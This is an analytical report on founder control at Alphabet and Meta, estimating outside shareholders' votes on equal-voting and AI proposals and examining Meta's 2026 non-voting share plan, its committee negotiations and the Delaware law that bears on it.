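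The founders also bear part of the financial loss from any mistake. Alphabet's proxy statement leaves out their non-voting shares, but Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a record of Brin's transactions, shows that he had about 359.8 million of them in February. With his 358.9 million Class B shares, he owns about 5.9 per cent of the company. Neither filing gives Page's non-voting holding. If he also has one non-voting share for each Class B share, the two founders own about 12 per cent, close to Zuckerberg's 13.4 per cent of Meta. *At Alphabet, There Are Only Two Shareholders Who Matter* (Ingram, 2017) put their joint stake at 11 per cent.

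If Alphabet spent $200 billion and got nothing back, Page and Brin would together lose about $25 billion. Brin would lose $12 billion, or about six cents of each wasted dollar, less than half of what Zuckerberg bears at Meta. Each founder therefore has a weaker financial reason than Zuckerberg to stop a bad project, and may also leave it to the other to object.

Investors have punished Google's AI mistakes by selling shares, though they have no power to vote on them. In February 2023 Google advertised its first chatbot, Bard, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. By the estimate of their stake above, the founders lost more than $10 billion on paper. Pichai and his managers had their own reasons to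 hurry, because Microsoft was about to add a chatbot to its rival search engine. The timing therefore does not show that the founders rushed Bard out, even though their strategy meetings had taken place about two months earlier. Pichai kept his job, and Google opened Bard to the public the following month.

### If Page and Brin disagree

Page and Brin need each other's votes to elect the board, but no footnote to their holdings in the proxy statement mentions a voting agreement between them. If they opposed each other, the outside shareholders, who ordinarily cannot change the result, would decide it. With a turnout like that of June 2026, Page would need about 47 per cent of the other votes cast to win, and Brin about 53 per cent.

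The two have not fought such a contest in public. Boardroom Alpha lists Page's support at his most recent re-election before the 2026 meeting as 80.9 per cent and Brin's as 98.0 per cent. Brin cannot have voted his shares against Page, because he holds about a quarter of all votes and Page could not then have received much more than 75 per cent. The opposition to Page must have come largely from other shareholders, who evidently distinguish between the two founders even though they cannot remove either.

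A private disagreement between the founders would be much harder to detect. If Brin wanted Gemini released faster and Page did not, Pichai could follow his own judgment, because neither founder alone could replace the board. The founders' unused voting power constrains him most when they agree and both care about a decision. On other questions, he may have nearly as much freedom as a chief executive with scattered shareholders, and less reason to worry about investors.

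### If one of them sells or dies

Either founder can end their joint majority without the other's consent by selling about 70 million Class B shares, less than a fifth of either man's holding. But a founder who needs cash can sell non-voting shares first. Brin's non-voting shares were worth about $140 billion at Alphabet's market value of $4.7 trillion around the June meeting, and selling all of them would halve his stake without reducing his votes.

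In February 2026 Brin gave away 437,500 Class A shares and the same number of non-voting shares. He probably converted Class B shares to get the Class A shares, since he holds few Class A shares himself. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 837 million Class B shares in late January, about a million more than in April. The founders could make roughly 160 gifts of this size before losing their voting majority, so ordinary philanthropy does not threaten it in the near term.

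The table shows how voting power would change if all of one or both founders' Class B shares became Class A and nobody else's holdings changed.

| Whose shares convert | Total votes | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 14,181 million | 52.7%, held jointly |
| Page's | 10,680 million | Brin 33.6% |
| Brin's | 10,951 million | Page 35.5% |
| Both | 7,450 million | 10.0% if they or their heirs keep the shares |

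A founder left with a third of the votes could no longer elect the board alone, but he would still be very hard to outvote. If shareholders with 90 per cent of the votes took part, Brin could win an election with his own shares and about one in five of the other votes cast. Delaware's corporate statute, as amended in 2025, can treat someone with a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder if he also has managerial authority over the company. Brin would only just reach that threshold, and a court might then have to consider whether his unofficial role at Gemini gives him such authority.

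Under the rules in Google's 2004 prospectus, a founder's Class B shares convert to Class A when he dies, unless he leaves voting control over them to the other founder, in which case they convert nine months later. Unless Alphabet has changed this rule since it became the parent company, a survivor who was left that control would have a majority of the votes for up to nine months, then roughly the share shown in the table. The founders' children could inherit the shares, but without ten votes each. Meta has no equivalent rule.

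At the 2017 meeting, a NorthStar Asset Management representative speaking for a fund that wanted equal votes said "relying on two or three people" was a governance risk, Ingram reported. The conversion rule limits how long that reliance can last, but the founders are 53 and 52, so the limit may be decades away. Pichai is also 53. The board's committees plan for his succession, and the full board is supposed to help choose his replacement. When the board decides who runs Alphabet's AI work next, Page and Brin will probably still be able to replace the board.

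## What outside shareholders ask for, and how their votes count

Outside investors at Meta and Alphabet cannot replace the board, but they can put a request on the annual ballot and find out how many other shareholders agree. The founders' votes defeat these requests and make them look less popular than they are. Subtracting the founders' votes from the announced totals gives a reasonable estimate of how everyone else voted. In 2026 outsiders overwhelmingly supported equal voting rights, but only a third of them at Meta, and slightly more at Alphabet, backed the most popular AI proposal.

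### Getting a request onto the ballot

Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, a public company must print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, according to *Proxy Paper* (2025) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how fund managers should vote). At Meta's October 2026 price, four shares meet the $2,000 minimum.

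A shareholder can also raise a proposal at the meeting without the company printing it. One shareholder did this at Alphabet in 2025, asking for a report on preloading AI apps on Android. The proposal received 342 votes out of 12.5 billion.

Proposals are usually worded as requests because, under Delaware law, the board manages the company. In 2026 the fund manager NorthStar Asset Management asked both boards to take "all practicable steps" towards one vote per share. It suggested phasing out unequal voting over seven years, as the Council of Institutional Investors recommends, or over another period that the board could justify. Either board could have refused even if the proposal had passed, without the usual risk that shareholders would vote the directors out.

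Until recently, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most such requests for the 2026 season. Companies now decide for themselves, and a shareholder who disagrees can challenge the decision only in court.

The change mattered most at Amazon, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and the SEC's staff agreed with it on five. Shareholders withdrew three others and voted on the remaining four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

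Meta and Alphabet may have made so little use of their new freedom to exclude shareholder proposals because the most a vote could do was embarrass them with high support for a proposal. But neither company had tried to exclude many proposals before the change either.

### How to estimate the outside vote

Let F be the votes for a proposal, A the votes against it, and B the votes carried by Class B shares. If every Class B share voted against, the share of other votes in favour was

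F / (F + A − B).

This formula leaves out abstentions and broker non-votes. Broker non-votes are shares whose owners gave their brokers no voting instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals. Meta had 212.9 million broker non-votes in 2026, and counting them as opposition would make outside support look lower than it was.

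Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reports the results of its May meeting, counts 342.3 million Class B shares as present, with 3,423.1 million votes. The proposal for equal voting received 3,647.7 million votes against. Subtracting the Class B votes leaves 224.6 million from outside shareholders, who cast 1,312.7 million votes in favour, or 85 per cent of their total. The table repeats this calculation for three other proposals, with votes in millions. The Alphabet totals come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

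| 2026 proposal | Meta, equal voting | Meta, AI data | Alphabet, equal voting | Alphabet, AI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 1,312.7 | 503.7 | 3,847 | 1,511 |
| Votes against | 3,647.7 | 4,446.9 | 8,503 | 10,807 |
| Announced support | 26.5% | 10.2% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Class B votes | 3,423.1 | 3,423.1 | 8,357.8 | 8,357.8 |
| Outside votes against | 224.6 | 1,023.9 | 145 | 2,449 |
| Outside support | 85% | 33% | 96% | 38% |
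| Support if each Class B share had one vote | 70% | 27% | 80% | 32% |

The last row best shows what equal voting would change, because the founders would still own and could vote their shares. With one vote for each Class A and Class B share, the equal-voting proposal would have passed easily at both companies, and the request for a report on AI training data would have failed by a wide margin. The row leaves out Alphabet's 5.5 billion Class C shares, which would also gain votes under NorthStar's plan, and nobody knows how their owners would have voted.

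The method works well at Meta because Zuckerberg owns almost all the Class B shares and the board he controls opposed every proposal. *Meta AGM Results*, a governance blog post by corpgov, subtracted only Zuckerberg's own votes and got almost the same results, with 85.2 per cent support for equal voting and 32.9 per cent for the AI report.

Outside support for equal voting is harder to estimate at Alphabet, because Page and Brin own only about 89 per cent of Class B. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts it at 95.9 per cent by assuming that all Class B holders voted with the board against the proposal. That assumption can only overstate Class A support, because if some Class B holders backed the proposal or stayed away, more of the votes against it must have come from Class A. The paper is therefore wrong to call its method conservative on the grounds that any Class B vote against the board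 would strengthen its findings.

If Page and Brin voted against equal voting and no other Class B holder voted, outside support was 79 per cent. If all the other Class B holders voted in favour, support among Class A shareholders was 74 per cent, which is the lowest estimate and still a large majority. Both cases are unlikely because the other Class B holders include long-serving directors who recommended a vote against, so the true figure is probably much closer to 96 per cent.

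When a vote is closer, the choice of whose votes to exclude can determine whether most outsiders appear to have supported a proposal. Alphabet's executive pay won 80.75 per cent of the announced vote, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 40.7 per cent of outsiders supported it. Removing only Page and Brin's votes raises the estimate to just over half.

Campaigners' figures also need checking. In its 2026 proposal at Meta, NorthStar claims that 88 per cent of outside shareholders supported equal voting in 2025. The investor network PRI reproduces the proposal in its database entry *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. By subtraction, the figure is about 82 per cent, a noticeable difference that does not affect the argument.

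The founders' votes also limit how popular any proposal can look. If every outsider who voted at Meta in 2026 had supported equal voting, the announced result would still have been only 31 per cent in favour. A low result can keep a proposal from returning, because a company may exclude a repeat proposal that won too little support the last time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts the minimum at 5 per cent of the vote at first and 15 per cent later. To get 15 per cent at Meta, a proposal needs about 49 per cent of the outside vote. The request for an AI data report got less than 15 per cent of the total vote at both companies, so it could eventually be excluded from the ballot even if a third of outsiders support it.

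### The results from 2024 to 2026

Support for equal voting and for the AI data report hardly changed between Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and the 2026 filing.

| Meta proposal | 2025, announced | 2025, outside | 2026, announced | 2026, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | 25.8% | 82% | 26.5% | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.6% | 66% | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on AI data usage | 9.9% | 32% | 10.2% | 33% |
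| Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | 6.5% | 21% | Not on ballot | |
| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | Not on ballot | | 6.6% | 21% |

In 2024 a request that Meta publish voting results by share class won 17.1 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. NorthStar puts outside shareholders' support for equal voting that year at 84 per cent.

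Fewer outsiders want Meta to publish vote results by share class than want it to abolish the classes, which is odd because publication is a much smaller request. A letter to shareholders published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mainly religious investors, pointed out that publication would leave the capital structure and voting rights unchanged. Some investors may have thought it unnecessary, since anyone can work out the results by subtraction. Glass Lewis describes the proposal's support as a near-majority, while the estimate here is about two-thirds. The difference may arise because the 999 million votes in favour were about 45 per cent of all Class A shares, including those not voted.

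Alphabet's shareholders considered more AI proposals. The 2024 and 2025 percentages come from the vote counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Alphabet proposal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | 31.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 96% |
| Report on AI data usage | Not on ballot | 12.4% | 12.3% | 38% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% | Not on ballot | 9.3% | 29% |
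| Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | Not on ballot | 3.7% | 12% |
| Human-rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 18.6% | 14.3% | Not on ballot | |
| Discrimination by generative AI | Not on ballot | 0.5% | Not on ballot | |
| Water use and AI | Not on ballot | Not on ballot | 1.5% | 5% |

AI proposals were much more popular in 2024, and two of them may have won a majority of outside votes at Alphabet. The 2024 filing does not give the number of Class B shares, but their votes can be estimated. If all Class B holders opposed equal voting, they had at most 8,676 million votes, the total cast against that proposal. They had at least 8,358 million, the 2026 figure, unless Alphabet has issued new Class B shares since. Assuming again that every Class B share voted against both AI proposals, outside support was between 52 and 56 per cent for the misinformation report and between 55 and 59 per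 cent for the advertising assessment. If some did not, outside support could have been below half.

Even so, neither proposal would have passed with one vote for each Class A and Class B share. The founders and other Class B holders would still have cast more than 830 million votes against, leaving the misinformation report with about 45 per cent support and the advertising assessment with between 46 and 49 per cent.

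Since then outside investors have become less willing to support AI proposals, or at least the ones put to them. Across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The requests changed from year to year, so the averages do not measure opinion on the same question. Alphabet's two misinformation proposals are not directly comparable either, since the 2026 one asked for an outside assessment of what more the company could do.

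Amazon has one vote per share, so its results are a useful check on the estimates of outside support at Alphabet and Meta. Its most popular AI proposal in 2026, for a report on how data centres would affect its climate targets, won 18.4 per cent. Similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta won about 7 per cent of all votes and an estimated 22 per cent of the outside vote at each company. AI proposals therefore also fail, with about the same level of outside support, at a company where outsiders' votes are not diluted.

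### Why outsiders want equal votes but reject AI reports

Equal voting gives fund managers more power in any later dispute, with almost no drawback for them. According to PRI, the Italian fund manager Anima declared its vote in advance and said it would be in shareholders' interests for voting power to match ownership. NorthStar also tried to connect the issue to AI. Its 2026 proposal at Meta said the company lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 because its AI spending alarmed investors. Investors who distrusted Zuckerberg's budget and investors who disliked his content rules could both vote for the proposal.

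A report on AI data is a narrower request, and managers tend to judge it on its merits. BlackRock and Vanguard have long favoured one vote per share in their published guidelines, but consider requests for reports case by case and ask whether the company has neglected a material financial risk. At Alphabet in 2026, the wealth manager Brewin Dolphin likewise cast all its votes for equal voting and all of them against the proposals for reports on climate goals and on water use and AI.

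Meta's vote totals also limit how the biggest managers can have voted. The five largest outside holders in Glass Lewis's 2025 paper, Vanguard, BlackRock, Fidelity's parent company FMR, Capital Research and State Street, together owned about 27 per cent of Meta, or 678 million shares. Outsiders cast only 273 million votes against equal voting that year. If the five voted all their shares, they must have cast at least 405 million votes, or about 60 per cent of theirs, in favour, and they cannot all have supported the AI data report, which won only 494 million votes in total. The totals do not show how each one voted.

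Proxy advisers' recommendations do not explain the difference. In 2025 Glass Lewis recommended that Meta's shareholders vote for equal voting, the publication of vote results by share class, and the reports on AI data and deepfakes. It thought the AI data report would help shareholders understand how Meta was managing AI-related risks. Outside shareholders supported equal voting by more than four to one, but two-thirds of them opposed the AI data report and about four-fifths opposed the deepfakes report. Large asset managers have their own voting staff and can ignore an adviser. Glass Lewis's rival, ISS, also has many clients, so Glass Lewis's recommendations were only part of the advice investors received.

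The campaigners behind the AI proposals are also a mixed group. The three proposals defeated at Alphabet in 2025 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, Inspire Investing and the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The first is a conservative group, the second a Christian fund manager, and the third a Canadian organisation that works for institutions such as church pension funds. Their proposals' share of the vote ranged from 0.5 to 14.3 per cent, so investors distinguished between them.

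The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal for a data report won the most support from outside shareholders in 2026. The report would cover risks to the company's operations and finances as well as to the public, which may have made the proposal easier for fund managers to support. None of the proposals in the tables included a request that either company delay a model or change how it tests for dangerous capabilities, so the results provide little evidence about whether investors would support one.

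### What Alphabet's board replied

Alphabet opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026. Its board answered the equal-voting proposal by repeating the founders' 2004 argument about short-term pressure, with the company's AI work as an example. It also pointed to its annual elections, independent chair and majority of independent directors, all of whom need the founders' votes to be elected. The board said the founders continue to "deeply oversee" strategy as directors, but their attendance records cannot confirm that.

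The board mostly replied to the AI proposals by saying it was already doing what shareholders wanted. Alphabet said it keeps an auditable record of the data behind its models and lets web publishers opt out of AI training. Shareholders concerned about misinformation cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17 per cent of the time. The board listed its defences, including a watermark for AI-generated content and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its models misbehave. It did not dispute the NewsGuard figure, and it admitted that language models sometimes give wrong answers.

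The Canadian association, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, wanted the audit committee's charter to cover AI and its effects on human rights. It complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties, where they had been since 2020. The board answered that all its directors oversee AI, and that a new Risk and Compliance Committee helps "as needed". It said that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change, but did not explain why it had removed the mention of civil and human rights.

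*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that this proposal was the only one that led Alphabet to act, because the company created the new committee before the vote. But the proposal criticises changes made in the month the committee was created, so it must have been written afterwards. An earlier campaign may have contributed to the decision to create the committee.

Only about 12 per cent of outside shareholders supported the change. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may have worried about giving busy audit committees more work. If that is right, even with equal votes, shareholders would have left AI oversight largely to the directors.

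### Votes against directors

Outside shareholders can also withhold their votes from directors who ignored them. In 2025 Glass Lewis advised Meta's shareholders to withhold votes from four directors, partly or wholly because the board had failed to act on a shareholder proposal. Two of them, Peggy Alford and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, each lost about 44 per cent of the outside vote. The other two, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu, each lost about 31 per cent. All four kept their seats and stood again in 2026. Andreessen then lost only 13 per cent of the outside vote, although Meta still had two classes of shares.

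In 2026 about 56 per cent of outside votes went against John Elkann, a Meta director. He had attended fewer than 75 per cent of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts. Zuckerberg's votes raised Elkann's announced support to 83 per cent. Elkann would probably have kept his seat without them, because Meta elects directors by plurality, which means an unopposed candidate needs only one vote.

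## Meta's 2026 plan for non-voting shares

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a third class of stock, called Class C, with a full claim on profits but no ordinary vote. Each shareholder would receive one Class C share for every Class A or Class B share they held. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the date the new charter takes effect. More than 2.5 billion Class C shares would then begin trading.

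The distribution would not change any shareholder's percentage of the votes or the profits. Someone with one share worth $650 would have two worth about $325 each. Meta could then sell new Class C shares, or use them to buy companies or pay employees, without reducing Zuckerberg's 60.6 per cent of the votes. Zuckerberg could also sell his own Class C shares without losing any votes.

Meta emphasised the money it could raise. It forecast needing "hundreds of billions of dollars", largely for AI, over several years beginning as early as the autumn of 2026, Carlos Méndez of Reuters reported. The shareholders who sued object mainly to what Zuckerberg could do with his own shares.

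### How small a controlling stake could become

A founder with ten-vote shares needs more than an eleventh of the voting shares, or 9.1 per cent, to hold a majority. Let N be the number of voting shares. The plan would add N shares without votes, making 2N in all, but the founder would still need only N/11 of the ten-vote shares. The smallest controlling stake would therefore be

(N / 11) / 2N = 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent of the equity.

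More generally, if a company has k non-voting shares for every voting share, the ownership threshold for control is 1 / (11 × (1 + k)). Each Class C share that Meta sold to investors would increase k. If Meta raised $300 billion at $325 a share, k would go from 1 to about 1.36, and a founder could control the company by owning 3.9 per cent of its shares.

Zuckerberg is well above these minimums. If he sold all his Class C shares, his stake would fall from 13.4 to 6.7 per cent of the company, and the gap between his votes and his ownership would widen from 47 to 54 percentage points. To reach about 4.5 per cent, he would also have to sell nearly 110 million Class B shares. The table compares his votes after sales of different sizes, assuming each existing share is worth $651 and Meta issues no new shares.

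| What Zuckerberg sells | His votes with today's two classes | His votes if he sells only Class C |
|---|---|---|
| $23.8 billion | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| $71 billion | About 50% | 60.6% |
| Half his stake, about $111 billion | 41.6% | 60.6% |

The new non-voting shares would make little difference if Mark Zuckerberg sold a small part of his Meta stake, but they would let him sell half of its value and still choose every director.

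Bebchuk and Kastiel, critics of permanent dual-class stock, call someone who keeps control with so little equity a small-minority controller. Their objection to small stakes would be stronger if Zuckerberg sold shares. With his present stake, he could accept a loss to Meta of up to $7.5 billion in return for a $1 billion personal benefit without being worse off. At 6.7 per cent the limit would be $15 billion, and at 4.5 per cent it would be $22 billion. Even so, 6.7 per cent of Meta is worth more than $100 billion, which would probably give him a strong reason to protect the company's value.

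### Whether Meta needed the new shares to pay for AI

Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary voting shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority, according to a company filing cited in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The share counts support this. Ending his majority would take 1.2 billion Class A shares, which would raise $780 billion at $651 each, or somewhat less if the price fell during the sale.

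Meta could therefore have paid for its AI plans by selling Class A shares without Zuckerberg losing control, unless "hundreds of billions" meant $700 billion or more. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Meta planned to raise $22.5 billion from Class A shares and $12.5 billion from preferred shares that later convert into common stock. Together, these sales would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes by about half a percentage point.

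The main reason to prefer Class C shares was that Zuckerberg had refused to support a large share sale that reduced his voting control. The special committee had to treat his refusal as a limit on how Meta could raise money, although it was one shareholder's choice. Meta pointed out that borrowing on this scale can hurt a company's credit rating. Meta also issues shares to its employees every year, and with Zuckerberg at 51 per cent of the vote, few more voting shares can be sold before he loses his majority.

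In July 2026 Zuckerberg also told Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, that a proposed California tax could force him to sell Class B shares and leave him with less than 53 per cent of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*. Proposition 40, on the state's November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026.

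The tax alone could hardly have reduced Zuckerberg's share of the votes to 53 per cent. At 5 per cent of a $240 billion fortune, it would have come to $12 billion. Selling enough shares to raise that would have left him with about 59 per cent of the votes, or 58 per cent if income tax took a third of the proceeds. To fall to 53 per cent, he would have had to sell about $53 billion of stock. His figure makes more sense if he was also counting new shares sold by Meta. For example, a $350 billion sale of Class A shares by the company, combined with the larger of the two tax sales, would have brought him to 53 per cent.

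### What the committee asked for and what it got

The negotiations lasted most of a year. Late in 2025, Meta's managers and directors concluded that the company needed much more money for AI and began to consider a new class of stock. Zuckerberg liked the idea but did not want the new stock, or his own later share sales, to weaken his control. Mint reported from the filing that the directors thought it would be unfair to other shareholders if he could sell shares while his control stayed fixed.

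Three directors formed the special committee that negotiated for the company: Kimmitt, the technology investor Charlie Songhurst, and DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu. In June they proposed sunset clauses that would take effect on Zuckerberg's death, disability or departure, or if his holding fell below half of what he owned when Meta issued the new shares.

The last trigger would have addressed the problem in the table above by tying Zuckerberg's control to a minimum investment. The others would have stopped him from choosing who controls Meta after him. He refused them all. Rzeczpospolita, drawing on the Washington Post, reported that his lawyer told the directors he would not give up power in a proposal meant to strengthen the company.

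A few weeks after the July conversation with Kimmitt, Zuckerberg's lawyers wrote to tell the committee that he was considering leaving California. In August, according to the shareholders' complaint, he asked for a new pay package and 20 Class C shares for every existing share. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) summarises the complaint, which relies partly on Meta's own filing.

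With 20 non-voting shares for each voting one, non-voting shares would have made up 20/21 of Meta's value. Zuckerberg could have sold 95 per cent of his investment and kept all his votes, leaving him with 60.6 per cent of the votes and about 0.6 per cent of the company, worth some $11 billion. The smallest possible controlling stake would have been 1/231 of the company, or 0.4 per cent.

The committee called the request "excessive". It offered a dividend of new shares that Meta would pay only if voters approved the tax, and only in the amount he needed to pay it.

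By early September the talks had almost broken down. The three directors discussed what they could do if Zuckerberg would not compromise, including "resignation from the board". Then, at a dinner with a larger group of directors, he announced that in four days he would list his Palo Alto house for sale. The directors sped up the talks, and by the middle of the month the two sides had largely agreed. The committee recommended the plan unanimously.

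| Issue | Committee's proposal | Zuckerberg's request | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | A dividend only if the tax passed, sized to the bill | 20 for each existing share | One for each existing share, whatever happened to the tax |
| End of his ten-vote rights | On death, disability, departure or a large fall in his holding | No such clause | No such clause |
| Extra pay | None | A large package, mostly in stock | None |
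| Residence | Close to headquarters | Free to leave California | California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions |

Zuckerberg and anyone he is allowed to transfer his shares to can immediately sell 20 per cent of their Class C shares, which is 10 per cent of his total investment. The limits on the other 80 per cent lapse gradually over eight years as long as he keeps leading Meta. CNA reported that Meta designed the limits so that, while they apply, he cannot cash out more of his stake without a matching loss of votes.

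The committee bargained Zuckerberg down from 20 shares to one and refused the pay package. Meta's board has long held that his existing stake gives him enough reason to work hard, and he takes a salary of $1. But his request for 20 shares was so extreme that he may have given up little by retreating from it. The committee won none of the limits it had sought on his control, and its idea of paying him only if the tax passed was dropped.

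That last concession became important on 3 November, when Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Under the committee's August proposal, Zuckerberg would have received no new shares, but under the October terms he could still sell about 68 million Class C shares as soon as they traded. The complaint values these shares at $23.8 billion, roughly twice the tax that would have been due on a $240 billion fortune.

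### The threat to leave California

The plaintiffs say the threat to move was empty, because the tax covered anyone who was living in California on 1 January 2026 and Zuckerberg could not escape it by leaving in September. This is a good point about the tax bill, but he might still have moved, because leaving could have spared him California income tax on later share sales and would have protected him from any future wealth tax. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028. But voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which limits the state's power to pass such taxes, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*.

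Meta's directors evidently took Zuckerberg seriously. The committee called it "critically important" that he work from headquarters, where he is closely involved with Meta Superintelligence Labs. It cited the difficulties Meta had when he was away from other managers during the pandemic. Meta also argued that the tax would leave him "paying to serve" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says*).

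Non-voting shares alone would not have kept Zuckerberg in California. Page and Brin already had such shares at Alphabet, and both left the state because of the proposed tax. Brin gave $102 million to a political committee he founded to fight the tax. Zuckerberg's agreement addresses the directors' worry through its residence clause, and he could have signed such a clause without receiving new shares if he had been willing.

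A board can reasonably make a deal to keep a valuable chief executive, but at most companies it can also reject the terms and hire someone else. Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu could refuse the deal or resign, but they could not dismiss Zuckerberg and expect to keep their seats. They discussed resigning, which suggests they knew how few options they had.

### Google's Class C shares and Facebook's withdrawn plan

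Google had a similar dispute earlier. In April 2012 it announced that it would distribute non-voting Class C shares, and shareholders sued in Delaware. The court approved a settlement in October 2013. According to CNA, Google promised to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded more than 1 per cent below Class A shares during the first year. Google distributed the shares in April 2014, and in 2015 calculated that it owed $522 million.

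The payment is evidence that investors value voting rights, even at a company where outsiders cannot win a vote. Google's founders kept their control, and the new class of shares became an ordinary part of the company's finances. A discount on non-voting shares would matter at Meta mainly because of the sales it plans. If Class C traded 1 per cent below Class A, raising $300 billion would cost existing shareholders about $3 billion more than selling voting shares.

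In 2016 Facebook also proposed a non-voting share class, so that Zuckerberg could give away 99 per cent of his wealth during his lifetime and still control the company. Shareholders approved it that June. Griffith (2016), in *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg’s Three-Class Share Structure*, noted that the result was no surprise because he held a majority of the votes, and thought investors had not resisted because the company was doing so well. But some investors sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

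Nine years after the company dropped its 2017 plan for non-voting shares, Zuckerberg still has 60.6 per cent of the votes, so he did not need those shares to keep control during that time. The new class is meant to finance AI and pay taxes rather than support philanthropy, but its effect on his control is the same. The 2017 retreat also showed investors that a lawsuit could stop a plan they had no hope of defeating in a vote.

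### Entire fairness and the 2025 safe harbor

The outcome of such lawsuits usually depends on whether the judge applies the business judgment rule or the stricter test of entire fairness. Under entire fairness, judges weigh fair dealing and fair price together. Fair dealing covers who proposed the transaction and when, how the two sides bargained, and what the directors knew. Fair price concerns whether what the company received was worth what it gave up.

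Price is hard to judge when a company gives each shareholder the same new share. Meta can say that Zuckerberg is getting exactly what everyone else gets, but the right to sell Class C shares without losing control is valuable only to him, because outside shareholders have no control to protect. Goshen and Hamdani made this criticism of Delaware decisions that treated formally equal terms as fair. The Meta case also involves a contract that applies only to Zuckerberg, and a judge would have to compare what it gives him with the eight years of residence and leadership it is meant to secure.

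Defendants rarely want to argue this at trial, so companies look for procedures that avoid one. In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court made trials harder to avoid in a case about the dating company Match Group. After the ruling, a company could escape the fairness test in a transaction with its controlling shareholder only if both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved.

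The state legislature removed half of this requirement in March 2025 by amending Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. One of the two approvals is now enough, except when the controlling shareholder is taking the company private, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor. A company that uses a committee has to meet several conditions:

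- The board must determine that the committee's members are disinterested.
- The committee must have real power to negotiate and to reject the transaction.
- Its disinterested members must approve the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence.

If a company meets these conditions, plaintiffs can get neither an injunction nor damages. If a listed company's board has found that a director is independent under the stock exchange's rules, the director is also strongly presumed to be disinterested, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

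The 2025 amendment matters a great deal at Meta. Under the 2024 rule, Meta could have avoided the fairness test only if a majority of outside shareholders approved Class C. Some might have accepted non-voting shares to finance AI, but about 85 per cent of the outside votes cast in May 2026 were for equal voting rights. Under the 2025 law, Meta needs only the approval of Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu, so the case depends heavily on how those three behaved.

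### The Cloudflare injunction

Five days before Meta's announcement, a Delaware judge blocked a similar plan at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, also hold ten-vote shares, but their combined vote had fallen from 60 per cent in 2021 to 50.3 per cent in June 2026. At the rate they were selling shares and the company was issuing them, they would have lost their majority by December.

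Cloudflare's plan was more generous to its founders than Meta's. For each Class B share, a founder would get one ordinary share and one preferred share that carried nine votes but had almost no economic value. The company would then distribute non-voting shares. The founders could have sold most of their investment and kept nine-tenths of their votes, subject to a rule about how much capital they had to keep at risk. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would remain attached to Class B shares with real value, so his threshold is 4.5 per cent rather than close to zero.

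An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that the plan let the founders take out more than $4 billion without losing control. The parts of the plan that went to a vote passed because of the founders' own votes. Only 15.6 to 17.7 per cent of other shareholders' voting power supported them, according to the National Law Review.

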